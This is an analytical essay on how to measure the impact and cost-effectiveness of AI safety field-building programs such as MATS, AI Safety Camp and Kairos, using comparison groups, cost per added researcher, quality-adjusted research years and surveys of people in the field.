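Suppose half of near-misses end up working in AI safety, and an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the program's effect at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people they need then depends on how large the effect is.

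| Share of participants working in AI safety | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 1,570 |
| 60% | about 390 |
| 65% | about 170 |
| 70% | about 93 |
| 80% | about 39 |

A rise from 50% to 65% would be a very good result for a few months of training, and detecting it would take about 340 people, split evenly between participants and near-misses. With waitlists of 63, MATS would need three cohorts to collect enough near-misses. ARENA, which takes around 30 people at a time, would need six cohorts to collect enough participants, and LASR Labs would need at least eleven.

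Fodor and Tidmarsh suggested randomizing admission for about 60 borderline applicants to a conference. With 30 people in each group, the study would have only about a 22% chance of detecting even a 15-point effect.

A discontinuity design needs more people than a lottery because it has to separate the effect of getting in from the effect of having a higher score, and admission and score are closely related. It needs four times as many people if scores are evenly spread, the cutoff is in the middle, and the relationship between score and outcome is a straight line, which would mean about 1,360 people for the same 15-point effect.

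Thomas-Walters therefore recommends pooling data from several programs or settling for a simple near-miss comparison. Pooling loses some detail because the result is an average across different kinds of programs, such as bootcamps and research fellowships. It also works only if the programs use the same definition of a job in AI safety.

Small studies are easy to misread. Suppose 33 of 60 participants and 30 of 60 narrowly rejected applicants are working in the field. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −13 to +23. A funder should not take "no significant effect" to mean that the program failed, because these results would also fit a very successful program. Evaluators should publish the interval, and decide before they start whether they can find enough people to make it narrow enough to be useful.

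### Objections from the people who run programs

A comparison group is useful even if, as Kidd objects, MATS mainly exists to speed people up, because it can measure speed too. But the timing of the follow-up matters. Suppose every participant finds a safety job after 7 months and every near-miss after 17. A check at 12 months would find all of the participants and none of the near-misses in safety jobs, while a check at 18 months would find no difference. Counting the months each person has worked in the field over three years gives 29 for participants and 19 for near-misses, which correctly shows that the program sped people up by ten months.

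Kidd's second objection is that mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows. The best mentors want to work only with the strongest applicants, and MATS cannot make them accept anyone else. This is a serious objection to a lottery run by the program's staff. As Thomas-Walters replied, it doesn't apply to a study of past applicants, because no mentor would have to take a fellow they didn't choose. Mentors could also stay in charge under a lottery if it were used only when a mentor was undecided between two applicants.

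Time is another concern. Kidd expects artificial general intelligence within a few years and thinks that a slightly worse cohort could do lasting damage. Another commenter thought that measuring career effects properly might take three to five years. Much of that time has already passed for earlier cohorts, so a program could start with people who applied in 2023 or 2024. Even a new lottery should weaken the cohort only slightly if the program limits it to applicants it can't rank against each other. If it expects one applicant to do much better than another, the two shouldn't be in the same draw.

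Some commenters thought a lottery was unfair at a critical point in someone's career. Others thought it was acceptable if applicants knew the rules in advance, arguing that the ranking of good applicants is mostly noise.

Kidd also asked what anyone would do with the answer. He suggested that it might help funders compare fellowships with academic grants, or help staff like him find more useful work. The commenter who had proposed a lottery thought the details would be more valuable, such as learning that a program got people more jobs but not better ones. Another commenter thought all this was a distraction and preferred to choose a short-term measure of performance and pay a talented manager to improve it. The danger is that a manager told to raise the placement rate could do so most easily by admitting people who were about to get a job anyway.

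The ML4Good organizer's deeper worry was that a study at the cutoff leaves out the top few participants, who matter most to the bootcamp. Thomas-Walters accepts that such a study estimates the effect only for people near the cutoff. It can help a funder decide whether a program should take 70 people instead of 60, but it may not show whether the program should exist. Thomas-Walters suspects that most of the strongest applicants would have entered the field anyway, in which case people near the cutoff may gain the most, but nobody has data to settle this.

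People who received an offer but did not come are one possible comparison group for the strongest participants. Fodor and Tidmarsh approached such people for their control group, but a single conference had far too few of them. They thought that combining several years of conferences might provide enough. The reason for not coming would matter a great deal, because someone who couldn't get a visa is a fairer comparison than someone who turned down MATS for a job at a safety organization.

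Finally, a program's selection of participants may itself be useful. Employers with little time to recruit can save effort by treating admission to a competitive program as a sign of quality. Thomas-Walters agreed that this is a service, and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. If screening were the main benefit, though, a program could provide it far more cheaply by testing applicants and publishing the results, without paying for three months of stipends and housing.

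A lottery could help separate the fellowship's value as a credential from the value of taking part. One commenter proposed giving the losers a certificate showing that they had qualified for a place and missed out only in the draw. If employers took the certificate as seriously as the fellowship, any remaining difference between winners and losers would come from the training, the mentor and the contacts.

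## Calculating the cost of each added researcher

Dividing a program's cost by the number of people it added to the field gives a price that a funder can compare with other uses of the money:

cost per added researcher = full cost ÷ (participants × share who become researchers because of the program)

The invented program in the previous section had 80 alumni working in AI safety but enlarged the field by 12 people. If it cost $1.2 million, it paid $15,000 per placement and $100,000 per added researcher. The hardest part to estimate is the share of placements that add a researcher to the field. This share is usually small, so a modest error can change the result considerably. For example, lowering the estimate from 10% to 5% doubles the cost per added researcher.

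### Eight people out of 101

The fullest calculation of this kind is in Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin published in January 2024. The camp's organizers commissioned it for $10,000. Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp, so Holton, who had no ties to it, did the investigation. The directors and the organizers could comment on a draft.

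Holton counted only people whom the camp had turned into researchers, and assumed that it did nothing for people who were already researchers. One source was a survey that 24 of 249 past participants answered. Four of the 24 (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Leech, a director of the firm doing the assessment, was among those who called the camp pivotal.

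Holton relied more on a second source, the careers of 101 participants from camps 4 to 6. These camps all ran online, and enough time had passed for publications to appear. Twenty-one of the participants had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but published at least one thing afterward, not counting their camp project or its follow-ups. Holton then excluded people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, reasoning that they might well have succeeded anyway. That left eight people (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

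Prior experience only roughly indicates what participants would have done without the camp. An experienced AI researcher may have needed it to turn to safety, while a beginner who applied may already have been heading there. Following up rejected applicants would have been a stronger test. A single publication is also a lenient standard for counting someone as a researcher, although some of the eight far exceed it. Holton gives Fabien Roger, who went to Redwood Research, as a typical case. Holton had expected to find that nearly everyone was already heading for the field, and was surprised that several people had clearly changed direction.

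Holton's final estimate, with 70% confidence, was a conversion rate of 5–10%. With only 101 people, sampling error alone gives a 70% range about that wide, so the estimate makes almost no allowance for misjudging any of the eight.

### From a percentage to a price

The organizers proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Holton assumed 100 participants. The table applies the lowest and highest budgets to each conversion rate the data could support.

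| Conversion rate | Where it comes from | Cost per researcher at $60,000 | At $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | Survey, if no non-respondent was converted | $37,000 | $187,000 |
| 5% | Low end of Holton's range | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 7.9% | Eight of the 101 | $7,600 | $38,000 |
| 10% | High end of Holton's range | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 17% | Survey respondents only | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| 21% | All 21 new authors | $2,900 | $14,000 |

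Holton published the four costs in the 5% and 10% rows and labeled the $60,000 figure pessimistic. The summary includes only the middle two, as "roughly $12–30K per researcher", and AI Safety Camp repeated that range in a fundraising appeal.

Holton's conversion rates imply a cost per added researcher of $6,000 to $12,000 on the smaller budget and $30,000 to $60,000 on the $300,000 budget. The published range of $12,000 to $30,000 falls between the two. It would suit a budget of about $120,000 to $150,000, but a donor considering the $300,000 version should have expected to pay at least $30,000 per researcher, the top of the published range. Later in the same assessment, Holton uses a figure of about $40,000 without explaining the change.

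The conversion rate also comes from camps much smaller than those whose cost it is used to estimate. Camp 4 had 32 participants, while the camp running when the assessment came out had 130, spread over 26 projects. If a larger camp has to accept less promising people, the rate will fall. Jan Kulveit, a commenter, thought the camps differed too much in format, leadership and participants to be evaluated together. Holton replied that this was why the tracking covered only the three online camps. That makes the camps in the estimate more comparable, but donors can learn little from it about the earlier camps, which met in person.

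The camp's budget also covers only part of the full cost of producing a researcher, so its cost per researcher is best read as the cost of the camp's own contribution. One alumnus described leaving a job, doing the camp, attending MATS twice and then living on research grants for about a year. MATS and the grantmaker paid far more for this person than the camp did.

### The comparison with upskilling grants

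Holton compared the camp's cost with the Long-Term Future Fund's grants to people learning new skills, which averaged $53,000 on an annual basis. Holton assumed that every grant produced a researcher who would otherwise not have entered the field, which is generous to the grants. The camp still cost less, at $12,000 to $30,000 per added researcher.

At $60,000 per added researcher, the camp would cost more than a $53,000 upskilling grant. That grant also covers a full year, and someone who needs only six months of support would cost half as much. But the assumption that every grantee is an added researcher is generous to the grants, and it matters more than either point. If only one grantee in four were, a year's grant would cost $212,000 per added researcher, more than the worst case in the table. Holton's conclusion that the camp compares well therefore seems right, provided the two are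 substitutes. Holton accepts that they are not quite, since the camp takes people at an earlier stage and many will need a grant or a program like MATS afterward.

### Counting research years instead of people

A count of researchers treats a professor who moves permanently into safety the same as a student who writes one paper. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and field-building, tried to fix this in 2023 with a set of cost-effectiveness models. Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), a year of work that scores 1 on all seven factors below.

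| Factor | What scores 1 | Other values in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | 2,000 hours a year | In proportion to hours |
| Scientist-equivalence | A research scientist | Professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | The average machine-learning researcher | 10 for an exceptional scientist |
| Relevance | Adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them) | 10 for research on trojans, 0 for irrelevant topics |
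| Productivity | The researcher's own peak | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
| Time | Research done now | 0.8 after one year, 0.17 after eight |
| Staying in AI | Certain to be in the profession | The probability of still being there |

For each participant, the model multiplies the seven factors together at every moment and adds up the results over 60 years, once with the program and once without it. The program's benefit is the difference between these two totals, summed over all participants.

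The time factor falls by 20% a year because, the center argues, young research fields often grow exponentially, so early work shapes more of what follows. If one line of safety research had started a year sooner, it might now have 20% more people. The center thinks 30% is also plausible, but acknowledges that others disagree, because the most useful safety work may need more advanced models than exist today. At 20%, one research year now is worth as much as six research years eight years from now. If research instead gained 20% in value each year, a research year now would be worth less than a quarter of a research year eight years from now.

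### One program, step by step

The Trojan Detection Challenge was a prize competition at a leading machine-learning conference. Trojans are hidden behaviors planted in a model and triggered by a particular input. The Center for AI Safety builds its estimate in four stages.

1. The budget is $65,000, of which $50,000 is prize money, and it attracts about 200 entrants. As a starting point, the model assumes that each one moves from irrelevant research to work with a relevance of 0.01 for 60 years. That is 0.6 QARYs each, or 120 in total.
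2. Many entrants are engineers, who count for a tenth of a scientist. The total drops to 45.
3. The model then replaces the 0.01 with a more specific guess. Scientists, professors and PhD students were already spending half their time on trojans (relevance 10) and half on other topics (relevance 0.1), an average of 5.05. Afterward, 2% of the less relevant half moves to trojans, which raises the average to 5.15. That gain of 0.1 is ten times the starting assumption. The engineers do not change topics, and the total rises to 360.
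4. Allowing for productivity, people leaving AI and the 20% discount cuts the total to 26.

Twenty-six QARYs for $65,000 is about 390 per $1 million, using the center's unrounded numbers. The discount causes most of the drop in the last step, because it reduces 60 years of steady work to the equivalent of about 4.5 years done today.

The long-run benefit depends on the 2% in the third step. If the prize moved 1% of that work instead, most of the benefit would be halved. A survey of 200 people would be too small to distinguish 1% from 2%.

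### From 4.7 to 29,000

The Center for AI Safety modeled seven real programs, four for students and three for professionals.

| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, 10 days for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine-learning safety for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
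| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at a conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social at a conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The student programs do badly partly because their participants will do most of their research years from now, and the model discounts later research. A lower discount rate narrows the gap. The model also leaves out the Atlas Fellowship's aims beyond technical safety research. It assigns no value to work by politicians or lobbyists either, so QARYs are unsuitable for comparing a research program with one that trains people for government.

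The social's 29,000 is an extrapolation to a million dollars of spending, which would pay for about 190 such events. There are not 190 conferences with hundreds of uncommitted machine-learning researchers to invite. The center also says that socials scale much less well than workshops and prizes, and it does not conclude that it should run only socials.

### What was measured and what was guessed

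The budgets are close to the programs' actual costs. Attendance is a rough estimate, and the figure for the social includes anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. Nearly all the other inputs are judgments, including the center's own relevance scores and its weights for how much professors' and engineers' time is worth.

To estimate the changes in relevance, the center asked people familiar with the programs what they thought participants worked on and how the programs might have influenced that work, then adjusted the answers for consistency. It calls this "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". It recommends comparing participants' research before and after the program with that of a control group, which would be a full retrospective evaluation. The current models treat each program as if it had not happened yet, and use experience from recent runs only to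 choose the inputs. The Atlas Fellowship's key organizers were too busy to discuss the inputs.

The center warns that two plausible views of which research matters could change a program's result more than a thousandfold. For example, its hypothetical "power aversion prize" has $15,000 less in prizes than the trojan competition and a topic ten times as relevant, but is otherwise the same. It scores 9,900 per $1 million, compared with 390 for the trojan competition.

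A reader who went through the code for the social found that its benefit came mainly from one line, which appeared to assume that 103 people each raised the relevance of their research by 0.2. Averaged over everyone, that is a 25% increase, from 0.206 to 0.257. The code divided by 400 attendees, although the expected attendance elsewhere in the model was about 312, so correcting this would, if anything, raise the estimate. The reader mainly doubted that an evening event could be worth half a research year per attendee, and asked whether the center knew of an especially valuable collaboration that had begun there. One such case would be better evidence than the assumption about 103 people.

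### Is paying a scientist really worse?

For comparison, the center also modeled paying researchers directly. Funding an excellent scientist to work on trojans for a year costs $500,000 in the model and yields 84 QARYs, or 170 per $1 million. Funding a PhD student for five years costs $250,000 and yields 8.7 QARYs, or 35 per $1 million. All three professional programs yield more QARYs per dollar than either of these options.

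Readers found the baselines confusing. One asked how a year of one person's work could be worth 84 years. The answer was that the model multiplies this scientist's 10 for ability by 10 for relevance, then reduces the result slightly for discounting and productivity. The student gets the same scores, but the model counts a PhD student as a tenth of a scientist, working at about half of peak productivity and doing much of the research in later years, which are discounted more. The reader accepted this but still wondered why one baseline lasted one year and the other five. Another reader looked for the scores of 10 in the published code and found every ability setting equal to 1.

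More seriously, the comparison treats its two sides differently. A conference attendee's tiny shift in interests can last for a whole career, while the funded scientist is assumed to stop working on trojans as soon as the funding ends. If the scientist stayed with the topic for the rest of a career, the 84 QARYs would become about 420, or 840 per $1 million, which is more than twice the result for the trojan competition. Even a one-in-three chance of staying would make the two roughly equal. The workshop and the social would still be far ahead, but their results depend most on the guesses about relevance.

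### Converting researchers into QARYs

A commenter on the camp assessment asked how the camp would score on the center's scale. Holton assumed that each new researcher produces ten QARYs and costs $30,000, which gives 333 QARYs per $1 million. This is close to the center's score of 340 for undergraduate stipends. Holton mistakenly thought it was close to the score for the center's summer course, which is 19.

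Joel Becker objected that the center would value an engineer at a tenth of a scientist, and that with a 20% discount even an endless career is worth only five QARYs. Holton agreed and recalculated. Ten years of work came to about 4.5 QARYs. If half of the new researchers are scientists and the rest are valued at zero, the result is about 75 QARYs per $1 million. A three-year delay before they start work would halve that. With the same delay and the camp's pessimistic cost of $60,000, the result is about 19, the same as for the summer course.

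In Arb Research's comment thread, the camp's score fell by more than three quarters in a few hours, although no one had learned anything new about the camp. It could just as easily have risen, because Holton had left ability and relevance at 1. If the camp's alumni work on topics that the center would rate at 10, as it does trojans, the score would rise from 75 to 750.

The two methods also count different benefits. Holton counts people who became researchers, and found eight. The center adds up small changes in many people, most of whom were already researchers. Holton's method would give the social almost no credit, since Holton assumes that established researchers gain no benefit. His count seems a better basis for an estimate because anyone can check the eight names, while the center's 2% shift has not been observed. But the count leaves out real benefits that QARYs could in principle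 include.

The most important of these is speed. It is the main aim of MATS, but a count of converted researchers leaves it out. If every month of Hanna's twenty-year career counts equally, the ten months that her program added are 4% of its value. With the center's 20% discount rate, they are about 17%, because they come first and earlier months count for more. Programs that only speed people up are therefore worth more at a high discount rate.

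### What is an added researcher worth?

A price of $30,000 or $60,000 is worth paying only if the added researcher is worth more than that to the funder. For Holton, this depends on who supports the researcher later. If a university or company does, the funder gets the research without paying more than the initial cost. If the same funder has to keep paying, at about $80,000 a year for a typical grantee, each new researcher competes for money with the weakest project the funder would otherwise support. Kidd objected to weighing the cost of adding a researcher against a year of an existing researcher's work, because a field can't have existing researchers without first adding new ones. Kidd also thought that training and mentorship were scarcer than money.

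Scott Alexander's 2024 *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports how 50 respondents valued various items relative to one extra technical researcher from a program like MATS. One item was $1 million in the hands of a good grantmaker. The median respondent valued this as much as eight researchers, which implies $125,000 per researcher. Answers varied widely, and Alexander rounded the figure to $100,000 and advised using it only as a very rough starting point.

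A commenter, apparently from MATS, pointed out that $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a MATS cohort, which puts that cost at $20,000 to $25,000. The unrounded median is five to six times that cost. Another commenter saw two gaps in using this comparison to argue for expanding MATS. First, Alexander had asked about a researcher "at the center, not the margin", and the last person admitted is probably weaker than the typical one. Second, most fellows have already spent dozens or hundreds of hours learning about the field, often at someone else's expense, which the cost of adding them to a cohort leaves out.

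The first commenter replied that applicants don't fall into a single ranking, because mentors have their own criteria and seldom compete for the same people. An extra place also sometimes lets MATS take on an extra mentor. The latest cohort was the largest and, according to mentors, the most skilled. The critic asked why MATS would not cut its weakest fellows if its budget shrank. Both have a point, but the latest cohort could be better because the applicant pool grew, so its quality doesn't show that extra places go to equally good people.

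### Average and marginal cost

The average cost of a program is its total cost divided by the number of people in it. The marginal cost is the cost of adding one more person. Suppose a fellowship spends $2 million on offices and permanent staff and $25,000 on each of 100 fellows. The average is $45,000 per fellow, but a 101st would add only $25,000. The marginal cost is the right figure for a donor deciding whether to pay for extra places, while the average is the right one for deciding whether the fellowship should exist.

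The same distinction applies to results. If 30% of the fellows are real additions to the field, the average cost per added researcher is $150,000. If only 20% of the people who fill extra places are real additions, the marginal cost is slightly lower, at $125,000. At 10% it is $250,000, so expansion costs more per added researcher than the program as a whole, even though each place is cheaper. Alexander's respondents priced an average researcher, and the MATS commenter compared that price with the cost of a marginal place.

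The cost of a place has gone up since then. Kidd put the cost of each additional MATS fellow at $40,800 in *What would your organisation do with extra funding?* (Howard and Tremlett, 2025), which invited organizations to make their case to donors. MATS was then supporting 100 fellows twice a year and wanted to expand to 120. For its summer 2026 program, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing, which would leave about $14,000 for housing, meals, travel and staff support. The stipend had hardly changed since 2023, so most of the increase must have come from other costs.

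Costs are still rising. In the call for applications that closed in September 2026, MATS offered a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks, twice the limit on other tracks. A technical fellow who used the full budget for three months would cost $67,200, including the stipend but not housing and meals. Computing time also helps the fellow's research directly, so counting all of it as a training cost overstates the cost of adding a researcher.

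At $40,800 per place and $125,000 per researcher, expanding MATS breaks even if about one in three extra fellows would not otherwise have entered the field. If all of them would have entered anyway, MATS would have to bring each one's entry forward by about 21 months to break even, using the center's discount rate. At $67,200 per place, more than half would have to be additions to the field. Nobody has published an estimate of the actual share. At AI Safety Camp's rate of 7.9%, each added researcher would cost over $500,000, but MATS takes people at a later stage and gives them far more help, so there is little reason to expect the same rate.

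Coefficient Giving, which funds much of this work, does not seem to rely on a cost per added researcher. In Multiplier's *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal admits to having no rigorous way to compare field-building with direct work and offers intuitions instead. In 2021, when Bergal split time between the two kinds of grantmaking, the field-building team seemed to Bergal several times, perhaps ten times, as impactful as the technical team. Bergal thinks technical grants have since become more promising but still considers field-building greatly underrated.

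## Asking people in the field what brought them there

An evaluator can also start with people who already do valuable work and ask what led them to it. One such survey can cover every program at once, and respondents can credit books, friends and chance conversations as well as programs. But it leaves out everyone the programs failed to bring into the field.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, ran two such surveys, in 2020 and 2023, partly to evaluate its own field-building grants.

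### Who got an invitation

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel, who ran the 2020 survey, wanted to survey people who did, or might soon do, longtermist work, which aims to improve the far future, often by preventing catastrophes. Such work includes biosecurity and building the effective altruism movement as well as AI safety, so the results don't describe AI safety alone.

Advisors in each field suggested names. As a guide, they were to name people they would rather give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization than lose from the field for good. Rose and Zabel wanted to know what had worked recently, so they preferred people whose careers had begun to look promising since mid-2017. They only partly succeeded, since respondents had on average first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015.

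Of the 242 people invited, 217 (90%) filled in the questionnaire, although it took perhaps three hours. Each got $200 to keep or donate. Non-response is a much smaller problem here than in the MATS alumni survey, which 46% of alumni answered.

The choice of whom to invite is a bigger source of bias. A funder that meets promising people through university groups and conferences will tend to invite people who entered the field that way. Some of the advisors also worked at organizations that the survey asked about. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. Many were so young that Rose couldn't tell what kind of longtermist work they would do, or in some cases whether they would do any.

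### Four ways of asking

Respondents first listed, without being shown the names of any programs, whatever had raised the good they could expect to do since the age of 11, compared with people of similar background such as siblings or classmates. They then picked the four most important items. Later they rated how much each item on a list of 34 organizations, writings, and groups or forums had helped or hindered them. Rose turned the answers into four measures.

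| Measure | What counted | What it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Top factors | The four items each person picked from their own list | Large effects on a few people |
| Mentions | Anything a person brought up in the open answers | Effects of any size on many people |
| Impact points | Ratings of the 34 influences, from −10 ("hindered a lot") to +10 ("helped a lot") | The total of large and small effects, minus harm |
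| Top influences | The three that helped most, mainly from the 34 | Large effects, but only of things on the list |

"Slightly helped" earned 1 point and "helped" earned 3. Respondents could give the top rating to only three influences.

Rose also calculated a second version of each measure, which weighted respondents in proportion to the estimated altruistic value of their careers. One advisor guessed the value of all 217 careers, other advisors corrected the guesses they disagreed with, and Rose and Zabel averaged the results. The weights are private, and Rose stresses how uncertain they are.

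Suppose a workshop helped two respondents a lot and a podcast helped eight others. The podcast gets more impact points, 24 to 20. If respondents name only their three biggest influences, the workshop probably ranks higher, because people are less likely to list something that merely helped. If one of the workshop's two respondents has a weight of 200 and everyone else has a weight of 50, the workshop also gets more weighted points, 2,500 to 1,200.

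### How far the ranking depended on the question

Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, lists seven influences that did well across several measures:

- 80,000 Hours
- the Centre for Effective Altruism
- local and university effective altruism groups
- the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford
- the writings of Nick Bostrom, Peter Singer and Eliezer Yudkowsky (counted separately).

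Their order depended on how the question was asked, though. On the weighted measures, groups came first or tied for first when respondents thought of influences themselves, but fourth or seventh when they worked from the list. Open Philanthropy's own rank changed far more, from first or second when respondents saw its name to 13th or 15th when they didn't. Respondents knew that it was running the survey and that it could see who had answered, and some may have been crediting it for other things on the list that it had paid for. Rose suggests mostly ignoring its high rank.

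Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about one in five had contradicted themselves. They had named an organization, work or forum among the four most important things in their lives, but chose a different one instead when selecting their top influences from the list.

The weights made less difference, because things that helped many respondents had usually also helped the ones with high weights. The main exception was OpenAI, which did much better on the weighted measures because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. Someone who thinks OpenAI has made a catastrophe more likely would give some of those careers a negative value and count OpenAI's high score against it.

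Organizations accounted for 60–70% of the impact that respondents attributed to the 34 influences, writings for 20–30%, and groups and forums for 10–20%. In the open answers, where people could also name individuals they had talked to, the split was roughly 40% organizations, 30% individuals, 15% writings and 10% groups. That split excludes the roughly 62% of open answers that fit none of these categories, which ranged from "the EA community" to a supportive family.

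The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard got 40–55% of the credit given to groups. They were older than many others, so a new group at another good university might do as well in time.

Before the survey, Rose and Zabel thought a few efforts might have had more than 100 times the impact of the rest. The highest-scoring of the 34 efforts earned only about 40 times as many impact points as the lowest, and Rose concluded that impact was more evenly spread than they had expected. The scoring limits how large a gap the survey can show, because an influence that made someone's whole career earns at most ten times as many points as one that slightly helped. Rose and Zabel had also chosen the 34 because they expected them to matter, which would leave out many of the weakest efforts.

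### Sixty percent of 329 people

Asya Bergal described the 2023 survey in Multiplier in March 2026. Respondents again named their four most important influences without choosing from a list, and 60% named at least one program or organization that Bergal's team was funding. The table gives some of the results.

| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
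| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EAG and EAGx, the effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 5 | 2% |

The 60% is a share of people, and the share of credit is much smaller. With four choices each, 329 people could name up to 1,316 influences, but the total in Bergal's full table is 426, including books and blogs the team did not fund. Someone who named a university group, a partner, a teacher and their own curiosity counts toward the 60% as much as someone who named four funded programs.

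Bergal warns that the team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that do field-building themselves, and that the funder's name may have made respondents think of its grantees. The team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data, but the published figures are uncorrected. Most of the effects date from 2020 to 2022. Bergal thinks people were more likely to find AI safety through effective altruism then, and that more people now come to it directly.

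These warnings can get lost when others repeat the number. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the "over 60%" figure to support its view that AI safety would have grown much less without active field-building. It describes the respondents as people in the field, though some were only likely to enter it. 80,000 Hours is also a grantee of the funder and came second in the table.

### What the missing failures could change

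Suppose 1,000 students worry about AI and 250 of them join a university group. Ten percent of the members later enter the field, and so do ten percent of the others, so the group has made no difference. But 25 of the 100 people who entered the field were members. If they all name the group as an important influence because they first talked about the subject there, 25% of the people who entered the field will have named it, the same share as for university groups in 2023.

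People's own judgement of what mattered is some evidence against this reading, but it has the same weakness as asking alumni what they would have done without a program. To rule this reading out, an evaluator would have to find the other 900 students and ask whether they had joined the group.

Because these surveys leave out people who took part in a program but never entered the field, they also can't be used to compare programs of different sizes. If ten respondents credit a fellowship and ten others credit an online course, the survey doesn't show what share of each program's participants those ten represent.

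| | Fellowship | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents who credit it | 10 | 10 |
| Participants | 50 | 5,000 |
| Share of participants who credit it | 20% | 0.2% |
| Cost per participant | $45,000 | $100 |
| Cost per person who credits it | $225,000 | $50,000 |

The fellowship and the course tie in the survey, but the fellowship looks 100 times better per participant and the course looks 4.5 times better per dollar. If the course takes 40 hours, though, its other 4,990 students spent a total of about 100 working years on it, and they may or may not have benefited. To choose between the two programs, a funder needs participant numbers and costs as well as the survey results. Some of the people each program helped will also not have received the survey.

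Harm is even harder to detect, because neither survey would have included people whom a group had put off AI safety for good. In 2020, negative ratings made up less than 10% of the points for all but a few influences, but all the ratings came from people who had stayed.

Asking people what brought them to the field can also undercount young programs. Rose thinks it often took two to four years from first hearing about the ideas to becoming known to the advisors. MATS began only in the winter of 2021–22, so its six mentions in 2023 are weak evidence of how good it was. Kairos did not exist until 2024. An evaluator could correct for this by comparing programs only on people who entered the field in the same year, but with six mentions, this would leave almost no data to compare.

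### When several influences were all necessary

Marius Hobbhahn credits MATS, his earlier grant and the donors who provided Apollo Research's starting capital. If all three were necessary, each gets full counterfactual credit for Apollo, and the credits add up to 300%.

Giving each program a third of the credit makes the total correct, but a funder deciding whether to close MATS would then underestimate the loss by a factor of three. Counterfactual credit can also add up to too little. If either of two workshops would have been enough to recruit someone, both get zero credit because closing one loses nothing, even though closing both would lose the person. Full counterfactual credit is the right measure for a decision about one program while the others continue. To add up what a whole portfolio achieved, the evaluator needs shares, or an estimate of what would have happened without any of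 the programs.

The surveys avoid totals above 100% by limiting each person's choices. In 2020, Rose also split some answers, for example giving half the credit for a career-coaching call to 80,000 Hours and half to the coach. But programs then compete for a fixed amount of credit. If a good new fellowship opens, university groups may drop out of some people's top four without becoming less useful.

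Ryan Kidd's case shows that tracking a program's alumni can give a different picture from asking people what influenced them. He took part in the MATS pilot before he helped run the program, so he would count as a success for MATS in an alumni record. When Bergal asked him what had mattered most, he ranked seven influences. His university's effective altruism group came first and Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* second. An unsuccessful application to another organization came sixth, and the research phase of MATS came last.

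### What alumni records miss

The best argument for working backward is that it can find influences nobody was tracking. Yudkowsky's writing got almost as many mentions in 2023 as the conferences did, and there is no list of people who read it. Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that his path began at 14 with Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. It continued through a summer program, the effective altruism group at Cambridge and a call with 80,000 Hours, and he nearly took a job in finance along the way. Adam Kaufman thinks he probably owes his job at Redwood Research to a conversation in a hot tub at a student retreat.

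This method also suits a field in which a few people may matter more than all the rest. An evaluator who starts from the founders of important organizations will include these people, whom a random sample of alumni would probably miss. Rose argues that when five respondents say something meaningfully affected them, that is worth knowing even if it suggests no wider trend, because each respondent represents so much expected value.

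The answers to the open questions also revealed no common influence from effective altruism or its surroundings that was missing from the funder's list of 34. The closest was the blog *Wait But Why*, which mattered to only a few people. This suggests the funder hadn't overlooked anything big, although people who entered the field by routes unknown to the funder were less likely to be invited to take part.

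The payments came to at most $43,400, a small sum compared with the roughly $26 million in grants the team committed that year. Respondents spent perhaps 650 hours in total.

In *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022), Claire Zabel wrote that the team had become more confident in its past grants and now spent less time evaluating opportunities and more time creating them. The survey was one reason for the change. Zabel also knew the grantees better by then, and far more money had become available. But a survey of successes is weak support for evaluating less, because it leaves out the failures that further evaluation might have found. Zabel expected to become much more pessimistic about the team's work if the community did not start to grow faster within a year or two.

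### The 80 people at Kairos

When Kairos announced its $50 million in 2026, it cited a "shallow retrospective" that had found around 80 past participants in full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations. Unlike Open Philanthropy's surveys, which asked people in the field what brought them there, the retrospective started from the records of Kairos's past programs. Kairos had an AI agent search for participants who now worked in AI safety. Staff then checked each match by hand and kept only those at organizations they considered committed to the mission.

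Kairos calls the figure conservative, and it probably is as a count of jobs. Staff checked the people the agent found, which removes false matches, but the agent will also have missed some people. Kairos also says that a large fraction of these careers are mainly due to its programs, because it reaches people early, many of them had not dealt with any other AI safety program, and it surveys participants before and after. These reasons make some effect plausible, but someone who used only Kairos might have used another program if Kairos had turned them away, and the surveys have no comparison group.

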